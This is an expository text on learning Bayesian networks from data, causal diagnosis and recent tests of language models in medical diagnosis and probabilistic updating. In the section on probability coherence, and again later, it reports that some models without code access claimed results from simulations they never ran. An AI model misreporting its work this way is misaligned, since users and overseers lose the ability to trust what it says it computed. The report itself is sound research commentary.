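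### Filling in the tables

If the arrows are already known, a program can estimate the tables by counting. Cooper and Herskovits (1992), in *A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data*, give an example with ten invented cases of a system that may have a fault and may show two findings, here A and B:

| Fault | A | B | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 |
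| No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | No | 3 |

Cooper and Herskovits generated the cases from a chain, fault → A → B, in which a fault produces A with probability 0.8. In the table, four of the five cases with a fault also have A. Their formula adds one to the count for each possible value, so it estimates this probability as (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.71. Adding one follows from assuming that, before seeing any cases, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

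The extra counts make almost no difference when there are thousands of cases, but they prevent a program from giving an event a probability of zero merely because it has not happened yet. That kind of mistake had ruled out correct diagnoses in Pathfinder.

### Scoring a graph

To learn the arrows as well, a program needs a way to compare graphs. Cooper and Herskovits scored a graph by how probable it makes the recorded cases, averaged over all the numbers its tables might contain. For a yes/no variable, the calculation produces one factor for each combination of its parents' values:

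(cases with "yes")! × (cases with "no")! / (all cases with that combination + 1)!

Here 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. Multiplying the factors gives the variable's score. For finding B, the ten cases give:

| Parents of B | Factors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2,310 | 1/2,310 |
| Fault | 1/30 × 1/60 | 1/1,800 |
| A | 1/6 × 1/30 | 1/180 |
| Fault and A | 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/20 | 1/400 |

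Adding an arrow from A to B makes the recorded values of B almost 13 times as probable. Adding a second arrow to B, from the fault, lowers that probability, because B's table then has four numbers to estimate instead of two and the extra numbers do not improve the predictions enough to justify estimating them. The formula therefore tends to give a lower score to networks with unnecessary arrows, without a separate rule against them.

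A graph's score is the product of its variables' scores multiplied by the graph's prior probability. Cooper and Herskovits usually gave all graphs the same prior.

### K2 and its ordering

A program cannot score every graph, because there are too many. Three variables allow 25 graphs, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Cooper and Herskovits's program, K2, narrows the search by requiring the user to order the variables. A variable's parents must come before it in the ordering, so the arrows cannot form a cycle and K2 can choose each variable's parents separately. For each variable, K2 starts with no parents, repeatedly adds the parent that raises the score most, and stops when no further parent would raise it.

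When the variables in the small example are ordered fault, A, B, the K2 algorithm draws an arrow from the fault to A. It then makes A a parent of B and does not add the fault as a second parent, so it recovers the chain that produced the cases.

Cooper and Herskovits then simulated 10,000 patients from ALARM and ran K2 on all or some of them:

| Cases | Correct arrows found, out of 46 | Arrows wrongly added |
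|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 33 |
| 200 | 42 | 19 |
| 500 | 44 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 45 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 1 |

K2 took about 17 minutes on a Macintosh II to process all 10,000 cases, and it produced the same graph from 3,000. Even the full set contained little evidence for the missing arrow. The extra arrow appeared because K2 adds parents one at a time and never removes one.

The test was easier than a real application. Cooper and Herskovits had worked out the ordering from ALARM's graph, which fixed the direction of every arrow in advance, so K2 only had to determine which of the 666 pairs of variables to connect. The simulated records also had no missing values, unlike most hospital records. Handling missing values exactly takes time that grows exponentially with their number, so in practice Cooper and Herskovits treated "unknown" as an additional value.

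Another program, PC, did not need an ordering. Clark Glymour, who had found the error in the argument against PROSPECTOR, developed it with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. PC tests which variables are conditionally independent and looks for a graph that fits the results, instead of scoring graphs. On the same 10,000 cases, it missed three arrows and added two.

### Why data cannot settle every direction

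The ten cases also show the limits of what a program can learn from records. The reversed chain, B → A → fault, scores slightly higher than the chain that generated the cases. If all 25 graphs are equally probable beforehand, the reversed chain has a probability of 11.2% given the cases, and the true chain has 10.9%.

More cases would not resolve this. The joint probability of two variables X and Y can be written as P(X) × P(Y | X), which suits an arrow from X to Y, or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), which suits the reverse. Both graphs can therefore represent the same joint distributions. The same is true of the two chains. Their scores differ slightly only because of the starting assumption about the tables, and some later scoring methods give such graphs identical scores.

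Graphs are equivalent if they imply the same conditional independencies. A chain and a fork are equivalent, but neither is equivalent to a collider, where two arrows meet. In Holmes's network, burglary and earthquake are independent until he learns about the alarm, so enough data would show that both arrows point towards the alarm. That would also settle the arrows from the alarm to the two neighbours' calls, since reversing either would create a new collider. Only the arrow between earthquake and newscast could point either way.

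Equivalent graphs give the same diagnosis from the same observations, so the direction of an arrow often does not matter for diagnosis. Predicting what a treatment will do requires knowing the direction, and determining it takes an experiment, knowledge of which event came first, or further assumptions.

### When simple Bayes is good enough

Researchers also used records to test how much modelling dependencies helps, and the results were often unfavourable. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) compared simple Bayes with three more flexible learning programs on 28 public data sets, many of them medical. Simple Bayes classified 79.1% of new cases correctly on average, and the others between 76.2% and 77.6%. It beat C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 19 data sets and lost on 9.

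Simple Bayes won even though many of the data sets contained strong dependencies among the findings. The average strength of the dependencies explained at most 4% of the variation in its advantage over each rival.

None of the three rival methods was a Bayesian network, but Domingos and Pazzani cite a comparison by Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt in which networks learned from data tended to be no more accurate than simple Bayes, and sometimes much less. The best results came from a compromise in which each finding could depend on the class and at most one other finding.

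Domingos and Pazzani explain that a classifier only has to put the right answer first. If the true probability of a disease is 51% and simple Bayes calculates 99%, the probability is badly wrong but the choice is correct. In their example, the program counts one finding twice.

With invented numbers, suppose two diseases are equally common. Finding A favours disease 1 by 4 to 1, but the records list it under two names, so simple Bayes counts it as 16 to 1. Finding C is independent of A given the disease:

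| Evidence from C | Correct probability of disease 1 | Simple Bayes | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 for disease 1 | 90% | 97% | Yes |
| 7 to 3 for disease 2 | 63% | 87% | Yes |
| 9 to 1 for disease 2 | 31% | 64% | No |
| 20 to 1 for disease 2 | 17% | 44% | Yes |

All four probabilities are wrong, but the choice is wrong only when C favours disease 2 by more than 4 to 1 but less than 16 to 1. If each finding, taken alone, were equally likely to give disease 1 any probability from 0 to 1, the double counting would change the choice in about 10% of cases.

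Simple Bayes also has fewer numbers to estimate, which helps when data are scarce. Domingos and Pazzani generated artificial problems that C4.5 could solve perfectly with enough training data, while simple Bayes would get 30 to 35% of cases wrong however much data it had. Simple Bayes was still more accurate with up to about 1,000 training cases, because C4.5 needed more data to find the right rules.

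This is a good defence of programs like de Dombal's, which had to pick one of seven diagnoses and learned from a limited number of patients. But it does not cover decisions that depend on the probability itself. In the first row of the table, a surgeon who operates only when the probability is above 95% would operate given the simple Bayes figure but not given the correct one. Domingos and Pazzani note that missing a disease and diagnosing one in a healthy patient are usually not equally serious, so putting the most probable answer first is not always enough. The defence also assumes a single right answer, which many of the patients in the QMR-DT study did not have.

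Even as a classifier, simple Bayes fails when findings matter only in combination. Domingos and Pazzani tested it on a problem in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds, and neither condition is informative alone. Simple Bayes was right 46% of the time. After the program merged the two conditions into one variable with four values, it was right every time. Deciding only whether a jar of jelly beans is the mixed one poses the same difficulty.

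Merging the most dependent findings, as Pathfinder's builders did, is not always the best remedy. In another artificial problem with six variables, simple Bayes was 92.8% accurate. Merging the two most dependent variables lowered this to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent raised it to 96.9%. Domingos and Pazzani got better results by testing whether each merger made the program more accurate.

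### Hidden Markov models and Kalman filters

Simple Bayes is a Bayesian network with an arrow from the disease to each finding and none between findings. Other models that engineers had developed separately also turned out to have simple graphs. In a hidden Markov model, widely used in speech recognition from the 1970s, a system moves through a series of states that nobody observes directly. One arrow runs from each state to the next, and another from each state to the observation at that moment. In speech recognition, the hidden states are the sounds a speaker intends, and the observations are measurements of the recording.

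The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and engineers used to track spacecraft, has the same graph. Its variables are continuous quantities such as position, with bell-shaped distributions instead of tables. A monitor could use one to follow a patient's blood pressure. Suppose the previous readings predict a pressure of 120, with a standard deviation of 2, and an instrument with a standard deviation of 4 then gives a reading of 130. The filter weights each figure by the inverse of its squared standard deviation, so the prediction counts four times as much as the reading and the new estimate is 122.

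Successive readings depend strongly on one another, but only through the patient's true pressure. The standard calculations for both models are cases of the message passing that Pearl described for trees. Researchers could therefore use the same methods for all of them and add an arrow when a model's assumptions were too simple.

### Structure learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent programs don't need to be given an ordering of the variables, as K2 did. *Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) describes FLOP, which searches for a good ordering itself. It chooses each variable's parents from the variables before it in the ordering, then moves variables one at a time to positions that improve the score. When no move helps, it swaps a few variables at random and repeats the search.

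They tested FLOP on 50 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, based on ALARM's graph. Since data cannot distinguish equivalent graphs, a program succeeded if it found every connection and every direction that the data could settle:

| Program | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| FLOP, 100 restarts | 82% |
| FLOP, 20 restarts | 74% |
| GES, a standard search by score | 16% |
| BOSS, an earlier search over orderings | 6% |
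| FLOP, no restarts | 2% |
| PC | 0% |
| DAGMA, which uses continuous optimisation | 0% |

These figures are little evidence of how well the method would work on medical records, because Wienöbst and colleagues kept ALARM's connections but chose the directions of the arrows at random and replaced its probability tables with linear equations plus random noise. On another type of simulated graph, FLOP usually found a graph that scored better than the true one. A better search cannot correct this error, because the wrong graph has the better score.

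Network size is still an obstacle for some methods. *Scalable Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks by Learning Algorithm Ensembles* (2025) includes tests on enlarged versions of ALARM. A fast variant of GES took almost 24 hours on about 9,000 variables and did not finish in the time allowed on 10,000.

Two of FLOP's three developers have since criticised the benchmarks in this field. In many simulations, each variable is the sum of its parents and some new noise, so the variance tends to grow along the arrows. In a chain where every step adds noise with a variance of 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program can recover the ordering by sorting the variables by variance, although converting one variable to different units would make this method fail. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) points out that rescaling the simulated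 data to remove this clue can make real connections harder to detect.

They also showed that which program does better can depend on the choice of graph. On the random graphs that researchers commonly use, few arrows are reversible, and FLOP recovered more of the graph than DirectLiNGAM, a program designed to find every direction from the shape of the noise. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables, where FLOP cannot determine any direction from the data it uses.

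*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, found similar results. It tested programs on real data sets and 1,200 simulated systems, some generated at random and others based on everyday processes or scientific formulas. No program was best on all of them, and programs that did well on the random systems did not reliably do well on the rest. Some of the newer programs train on large collections of simulated networks, so they may score well partly because the test data resemble their training data.

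Language models can also suggest arrows based on their training text, but that text may describe the test networks. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues gave a model only ALARM's name, and it listed the variables perfectly. The same test on four recently published graphs produced almost nothing. Results vary between models. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5-nano reproduced much of the chest clinic network but returned an empty list for ALARM. To reduce such recall, *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) withheld the names of its 26 test networks, including ALARM, and used substitute names for the variables.

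One of Srivastava and colleagues' newer graphs concerns Alzheimer's disease. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and invented arrows, a language model scored 0.54 on this graph, compared with 0.93 on the chest clinic. The Alzheimer's score rose to 0.67 when PC used the model's suggestions as a starting point, along with data. The "true" graph in this test came from five experts who disagreed substantially, and it kept an arrow if at least two of them had drawn it. Some researchers now avoid that difficulty by testing programs on laboratory devices with known mechanisms, where they can set a variable and see what changes.

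## Diagnosis since 2020: causal models and language models

Setting a variable to a value can change the probabilities of other variables differently than observing that value does. The networks in QMR-DT and Pathfinder dealt only with observation. They gave how strongly a doctor should believe in each disease after seeing certain findings. In the 1990s, Pearl gave the arrows in such networks a stricter meaning. In a causal model, an arrow from smoking to bronchitis means that making someone start or stop smoking would change their chance of bronchitis.

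### Observing, intervening and asking "what if"

In the chest clinic network, learning that a patient has bronchitis raises the probability of lung cancer from 5.5% to 7.0%, because bronchitis suggests that the patient smokes. If an experimenter gave the patient bronchitis, the probability would stay at 5.5%, because the bronchitis would not be evidence of smoking. Pearl writes this intervention as do(bronchitis = true). To calculate its effects, a program fixes the value of bronchitis, removes the arrow from smoking to bronchitis, and leaves the other variables' probability tables unchanged.

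Confusing observation with intervention can be dangerous. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) gives the example of hospital patients with pneumonia. Those who also had asthma had a lower death rate because doctors treated them more aggressively. A program that learned only the correlation could recommend milder treatment for asthmatics, as if asthma protected them.

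A counterfactual question asks what would have happened to a particular patient if something had been different. For example, would a breathless patient who has bronchitis, but neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer, still be breathless without the bronchitis? According to the network's table, out of 100 patients with neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer, 80 would be breathless with bronchitis and 10 would be breathless without it. If the 10 are among the 80, bronchitis is responsible for 70 of the 80 cases, or 87.5%. But the table would be the same if bronchitis somehow relieved those 10 patients and made 80 others breathless, in which case it would be responsible for all 80 cases.

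A structural causal model makes such questions answerable by adding assumptions. Each variable is an exact function of its direct causes and a hidden "noise" term, which represents every influence the model leaves out. The noisy-OR fits this form easily. Each disease either succeeds or fails in producing a symptom, and no disease can prevent one, so the answer for the breathless patient is 87.5%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual questions generally cannot be answered from data without such assumptions.

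### Ranking diseases by the symptoms they explain

Richens and colleagues argued that diagnosis is a counterfactual question, because a doctor wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms. That may not be the disease the patient is most likely to have. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease common among smokers, is quite likely in such a patient but unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Angina, pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

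They proposed two measures to replace the posterior probability. A disease's expected disablement is the number of the patient's symptoms that should disappear if the disease were cured. Its expected sufficiency is the number that should remain if every other possible cause were removed.

Some invented numbers for chest pain alone show the difference. Suppose 40% of elderly smokers have emphysema, which in this example cannot cause chest pain, and 4% have angina, which causes it 60% of the time. Other causes produce chest pain in 5% of patients. Of 10,000 patients, 728 would then have chest pain:

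| What produced the pain | Patients |
|---|---|
| Angina only | 228 |
| Angina and another cause | 12 |
| Another cause only, in a patient who has angina | 8 |
| Another cause only, in a patient without angina | 480 |

The posterior probability is 40% for emphysema and 34% (248/728) for angina, so ranking by posterior puts emphysema first. But curing angina would end the pain in 228 of the 728 patients, an expected disablement of 0.31. Removing every cause except angina would leave 240 patients in pain, an expected sufficiency of 0.33. Emphysema scores zero on both measures.

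Richens and colleagues tested these measures on a network of hundreds of diseases, symptoms and risk factors. Like QMR-DT, the network used the noisy-OR, but it had an extra layer for the risk factors. All the rankings used the same network, so any difference in accuracy came from the measure. The formula for the new measures has one term for each subset of the patient's symptoms, so each additional symptom doubles the number of terms, as in Quickscore.

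Doctors wrote 1,671 short case descriptions, each based on one disease, and other doctors checked that they were realistic. A separate group of 44 doctors then diagnosed at least 50 cases each. For each case, a doctor listed as many possible diseases as they wished, 2.6 on average, and the program produced a list of the same length. A list counted as correct if it included the true disease:

| Method | Average accuracy |
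|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Posterior probability | 72.5% |
| Expected disablement | 77.2% |
| Expected sufficiency | 77.3% |

Ranking by expected sufficiency did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors, while ranking by posterior probability did at least as well as 23. Over all 1,671 cases, expected sufficiency placed the true disease higher than the posterior did in 412 cases and lower in 31. It placed the true disease higher in 33% of cases with very rare diseases, compared with 15% of cases with very common ones. The choice of measure mattered less for the top-ranked disease, where accuracy differed by only 2.5%.

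This is good evidence that a program can produce better diagnoses from an existing network by computing a different quantity from it. However, the test probably favoured the counterfactual measures. Each writer began with a disease and described a patient suffering from it, so a disease that the patient probably had but that caused no symptoms could never be the right answer. The experiment also did not test a simpler remedy, such as dropping every disease that cannot cause any of the symptoms and ranking the rest by posterior probability, which would have put angina first in the invented example.

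Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) disclosed in *Author Correction* that all three worked for Babylon Health, whose doctors and epidemiologists had supplied the network's probabilities. They also released the case data and code so other researchers could repeat the comparison.

### Diagnosis without a network of diseases

Counterfactual ranking still required someone to build a network and supply its probabilities. Much of the later work on diagnosis has avoided this by using large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. They can read a description of a patient and name a disease without explicit arrows, probability tables or a list of diseases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) write in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that the earlier Bayesian systems were not widely used because it was difficult to get detailed probabilities from experts. Eric Horvitz, a co-author,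 had helped to build Pathfinder.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system instructs a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three most probable diseases and updates their probabilities "in a Bayesian manner" after each finding. The model writes these probabilities directly instead of calculating them from tables. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks tests that distinguish between the leading diseases, and "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the most probable one. Of the other two doctors, one watches costs and the other checks for mistakes.

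Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had also published the cases used to test INTERNIST-1. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient and must ask questions or order tests to learn more. A second language model has the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the system orders a test that the original doctors never did, the second model makes up a plausible result.

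One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered expensive tests including a brain scan, and gave a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO included toxic substances that the patient could have found in the hospital among the possible causes, requested information about hand sanitizer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

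Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported newer results in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references scored 22%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

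These margins are large, but the physicians worked alone, and hospitals normally refer such difficult cases to specialists. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so these cases cannot show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who has none. Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Most of the diagnostic skill seems to come from the language model rather than the panel. In the 2025 tests, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time. Adding the panel, with no limit on spending, raised this to 81.9%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The panel cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

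Language models have also done well on real hospital records. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI's older o1-preview model outperformed practising physicians using only the written records of emergency patients, in a study published in *Science* in April 2026. A preprint of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), includes a test on six unpublished cases. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources and 76% for physicians who could use the language model GPT-4. With so few cases, the differences could be due to chance.

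According to M3 Global Research, a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are possible.

### Are the stated probabilities coherent?

The MAI-DxO tests scored the final diagnosis and the cost, but not the probabilities on Dr. Hypothesis's list. A system can identify the right disease but give it the wrong probability, as simple Bayes often did when it counted a finding twice. Other researchers have tested models' probabilities directly. They usually define a model's "beliefs" as its stated probabilities, as *BASIL* (2025) does, and make no assumption about its internal workings.

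Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether such probabilities were consistent with one another. They gave three models 30 sets of related questions about future events. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes, for instance, should not add up to more than 100%. When each question went into a separate chat, more than half of the answers broke the rules of probability in almost every comparison. When all the questions in a set were in the same chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in three of the 30 sets and its smaller Gemma 4 31B in one.

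A doctor who asked about appendicitis in one chat and gallbladder inflammation in another might therefore get probabilities that could not both be right, a fault that odds-likelihood updating also had.

Filbry and colleagues then tested whether models changed their probabilities by the right amount when given new evidence. They invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments. The model received the prior probability of each class, a mathematical description of how each class behaves in the experiments, and the results so far. It had to give the probability of each class and choose the next experiment. Because the proteins were fictional, it could not rely on remembered answers.

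The results depended heavily on whether the model could work through the problem before answering:

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple worlds, immediate answer (five models) | Large errors after a few experiments |
| Simple worlds, written reasoning first (three models) | Close to the exact probabilities |
| Hard worlds, written reasoning first (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Large errors |
| Hard worlds, written reasoning and the ability to run code (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Close to the exact probabilities |

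Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that applied Bayes' theorem exactly and chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most probable class correctly but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B did as well as the exact program.

The hard worlds had no exact formula, so the right approach was to simulate many proteins. Models that could not run code sometimes reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation.

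These results show that current models can do the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem accurately when given the priors and likelihoods, but in medicine nobody supplies them. A second test, a game of twenty questions about animals, is closer to that situation because it compares a model's conclusions with the model's own estimates of how likely each answer would be for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B reached conclusions that stayed mostly consistent with its estimates for up to ten questions, but the estimates themselves may have been inaccurate.

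Both tests also make the assumptions of simple Bayes. Exactly one protein or animal is correct, and the standard of comparison treats the results as conditionally independent given that answer. The tests therefore do not show how well a model would handle two diseases in one patient or two findings that repeat the same information.

### What training changes

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had been trained only to predict text. Larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

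Further training can also help. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) studied models that recommend flights and must infer a user's preferences from earlier choices. One model had learned to imitate a program that used Bayes' theorem, and another had learned from a program that had been given the user's preferences. The researchers fitted simple statistical models, called probes, to the language models' internal activity to see whether it contained information about the user's preferences.

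The probes found little or no such information before the extra training. Afterwards they could recover it in both models, starting at about the 15th to 25th layer. The recovered beliefs did not depend on the order of the evidence, a property that the original definition of certainty factors did not guarantee. The probes' estimates of how much each new piece of evidence should change belief correlated only moderately with the correct values (up to 0.59).

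The researchers looked inside the models because wrong beliefs can lead to the same recommendations as correct ones. But choosing flights is much simpler than diagnosis, so the result does not show that such training would improve a model's medical probabilities.

### Explaining away in language models

In several studies, researchers have tested language models for explaining away, a pattern of reasoning that MYCIN's rules could not reproduce. They tell a model that an effect with two possible causes has occurred, and measure how much lower the model rates the probability of one cause when the other is present than when it is absent.

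In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away of the models tested, while the older GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed none. The researchers also fitted a causal network, whose answers had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.88 with those of each language model and about 0.77 with those of people.

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) extended the comparison to 30 models. Of these, 27 showed some explaining away, and 24 showed more than people did on the same tasks. On average, the people showed none. Dettki also fitted a noisy-OR network with a leak to each model's answers. The network accounted for up to 99% of the variation in the best models' answers, compared with 94% for people. A model can therefore answer almost as if it were using a small noisy-OR network, although nobody has programmed one into it.

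*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) again found that most models explained away more strongly than people. Asking a model to write out its reasoning often increased the effect. Most models also correctly treated the two causes as independent, while a minority made the common human mistake of treating one cause as evidence for the other.

A model can explain away too much. The earthquake only partly explained Holmes's evidence, so a model that ruled out a burglary entirely would also be wrong. People are a poor standard here because they usually explain away too little. The problems were also far smaller than a real diagnosis. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes their ability to reason about causes as debated.

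### Networks drafted by language models

A Bayesian network lets people find the source of a mistake. When QMR-DT diagnosed the wrong form of pulmonary hypertension, Shwe and Cooper could trace the error to a missing arrow. A language model has no such arrows to inspect, and although its written reasoning may help, that reasoning can be false, as the reports of simulations that never took place show.

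One way to combine the two approaches is to have a language model draft a network that people can then inspect. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes PromptBN, which gets the whole graph from a model in a single query, however many variables there are. The paper also describes a way to use data along with the model's suggestions. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses language models to obtain the probability tables.

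As with the tests on ALARM, a language model may score well on a well-known network only because its training data described that network. Probability tables are harder to test, because the numbers in a published network are often one expert's estimates, and matching them would not show that the model's numbers are accurate for patients.

Even an imperfect draft could save much of the time that Nathwani spent on Pathfinder 2, although an expert would still have to check it.

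Filbry and colleagues suggest a less demanding compromise. They think that modern models can update the probabilities themselves, without an external program that fixes most of them, but that a system should still keep an explicit record of its current probabilities. Each new conversation could then start from the same numbers, and a person could check them along the way.
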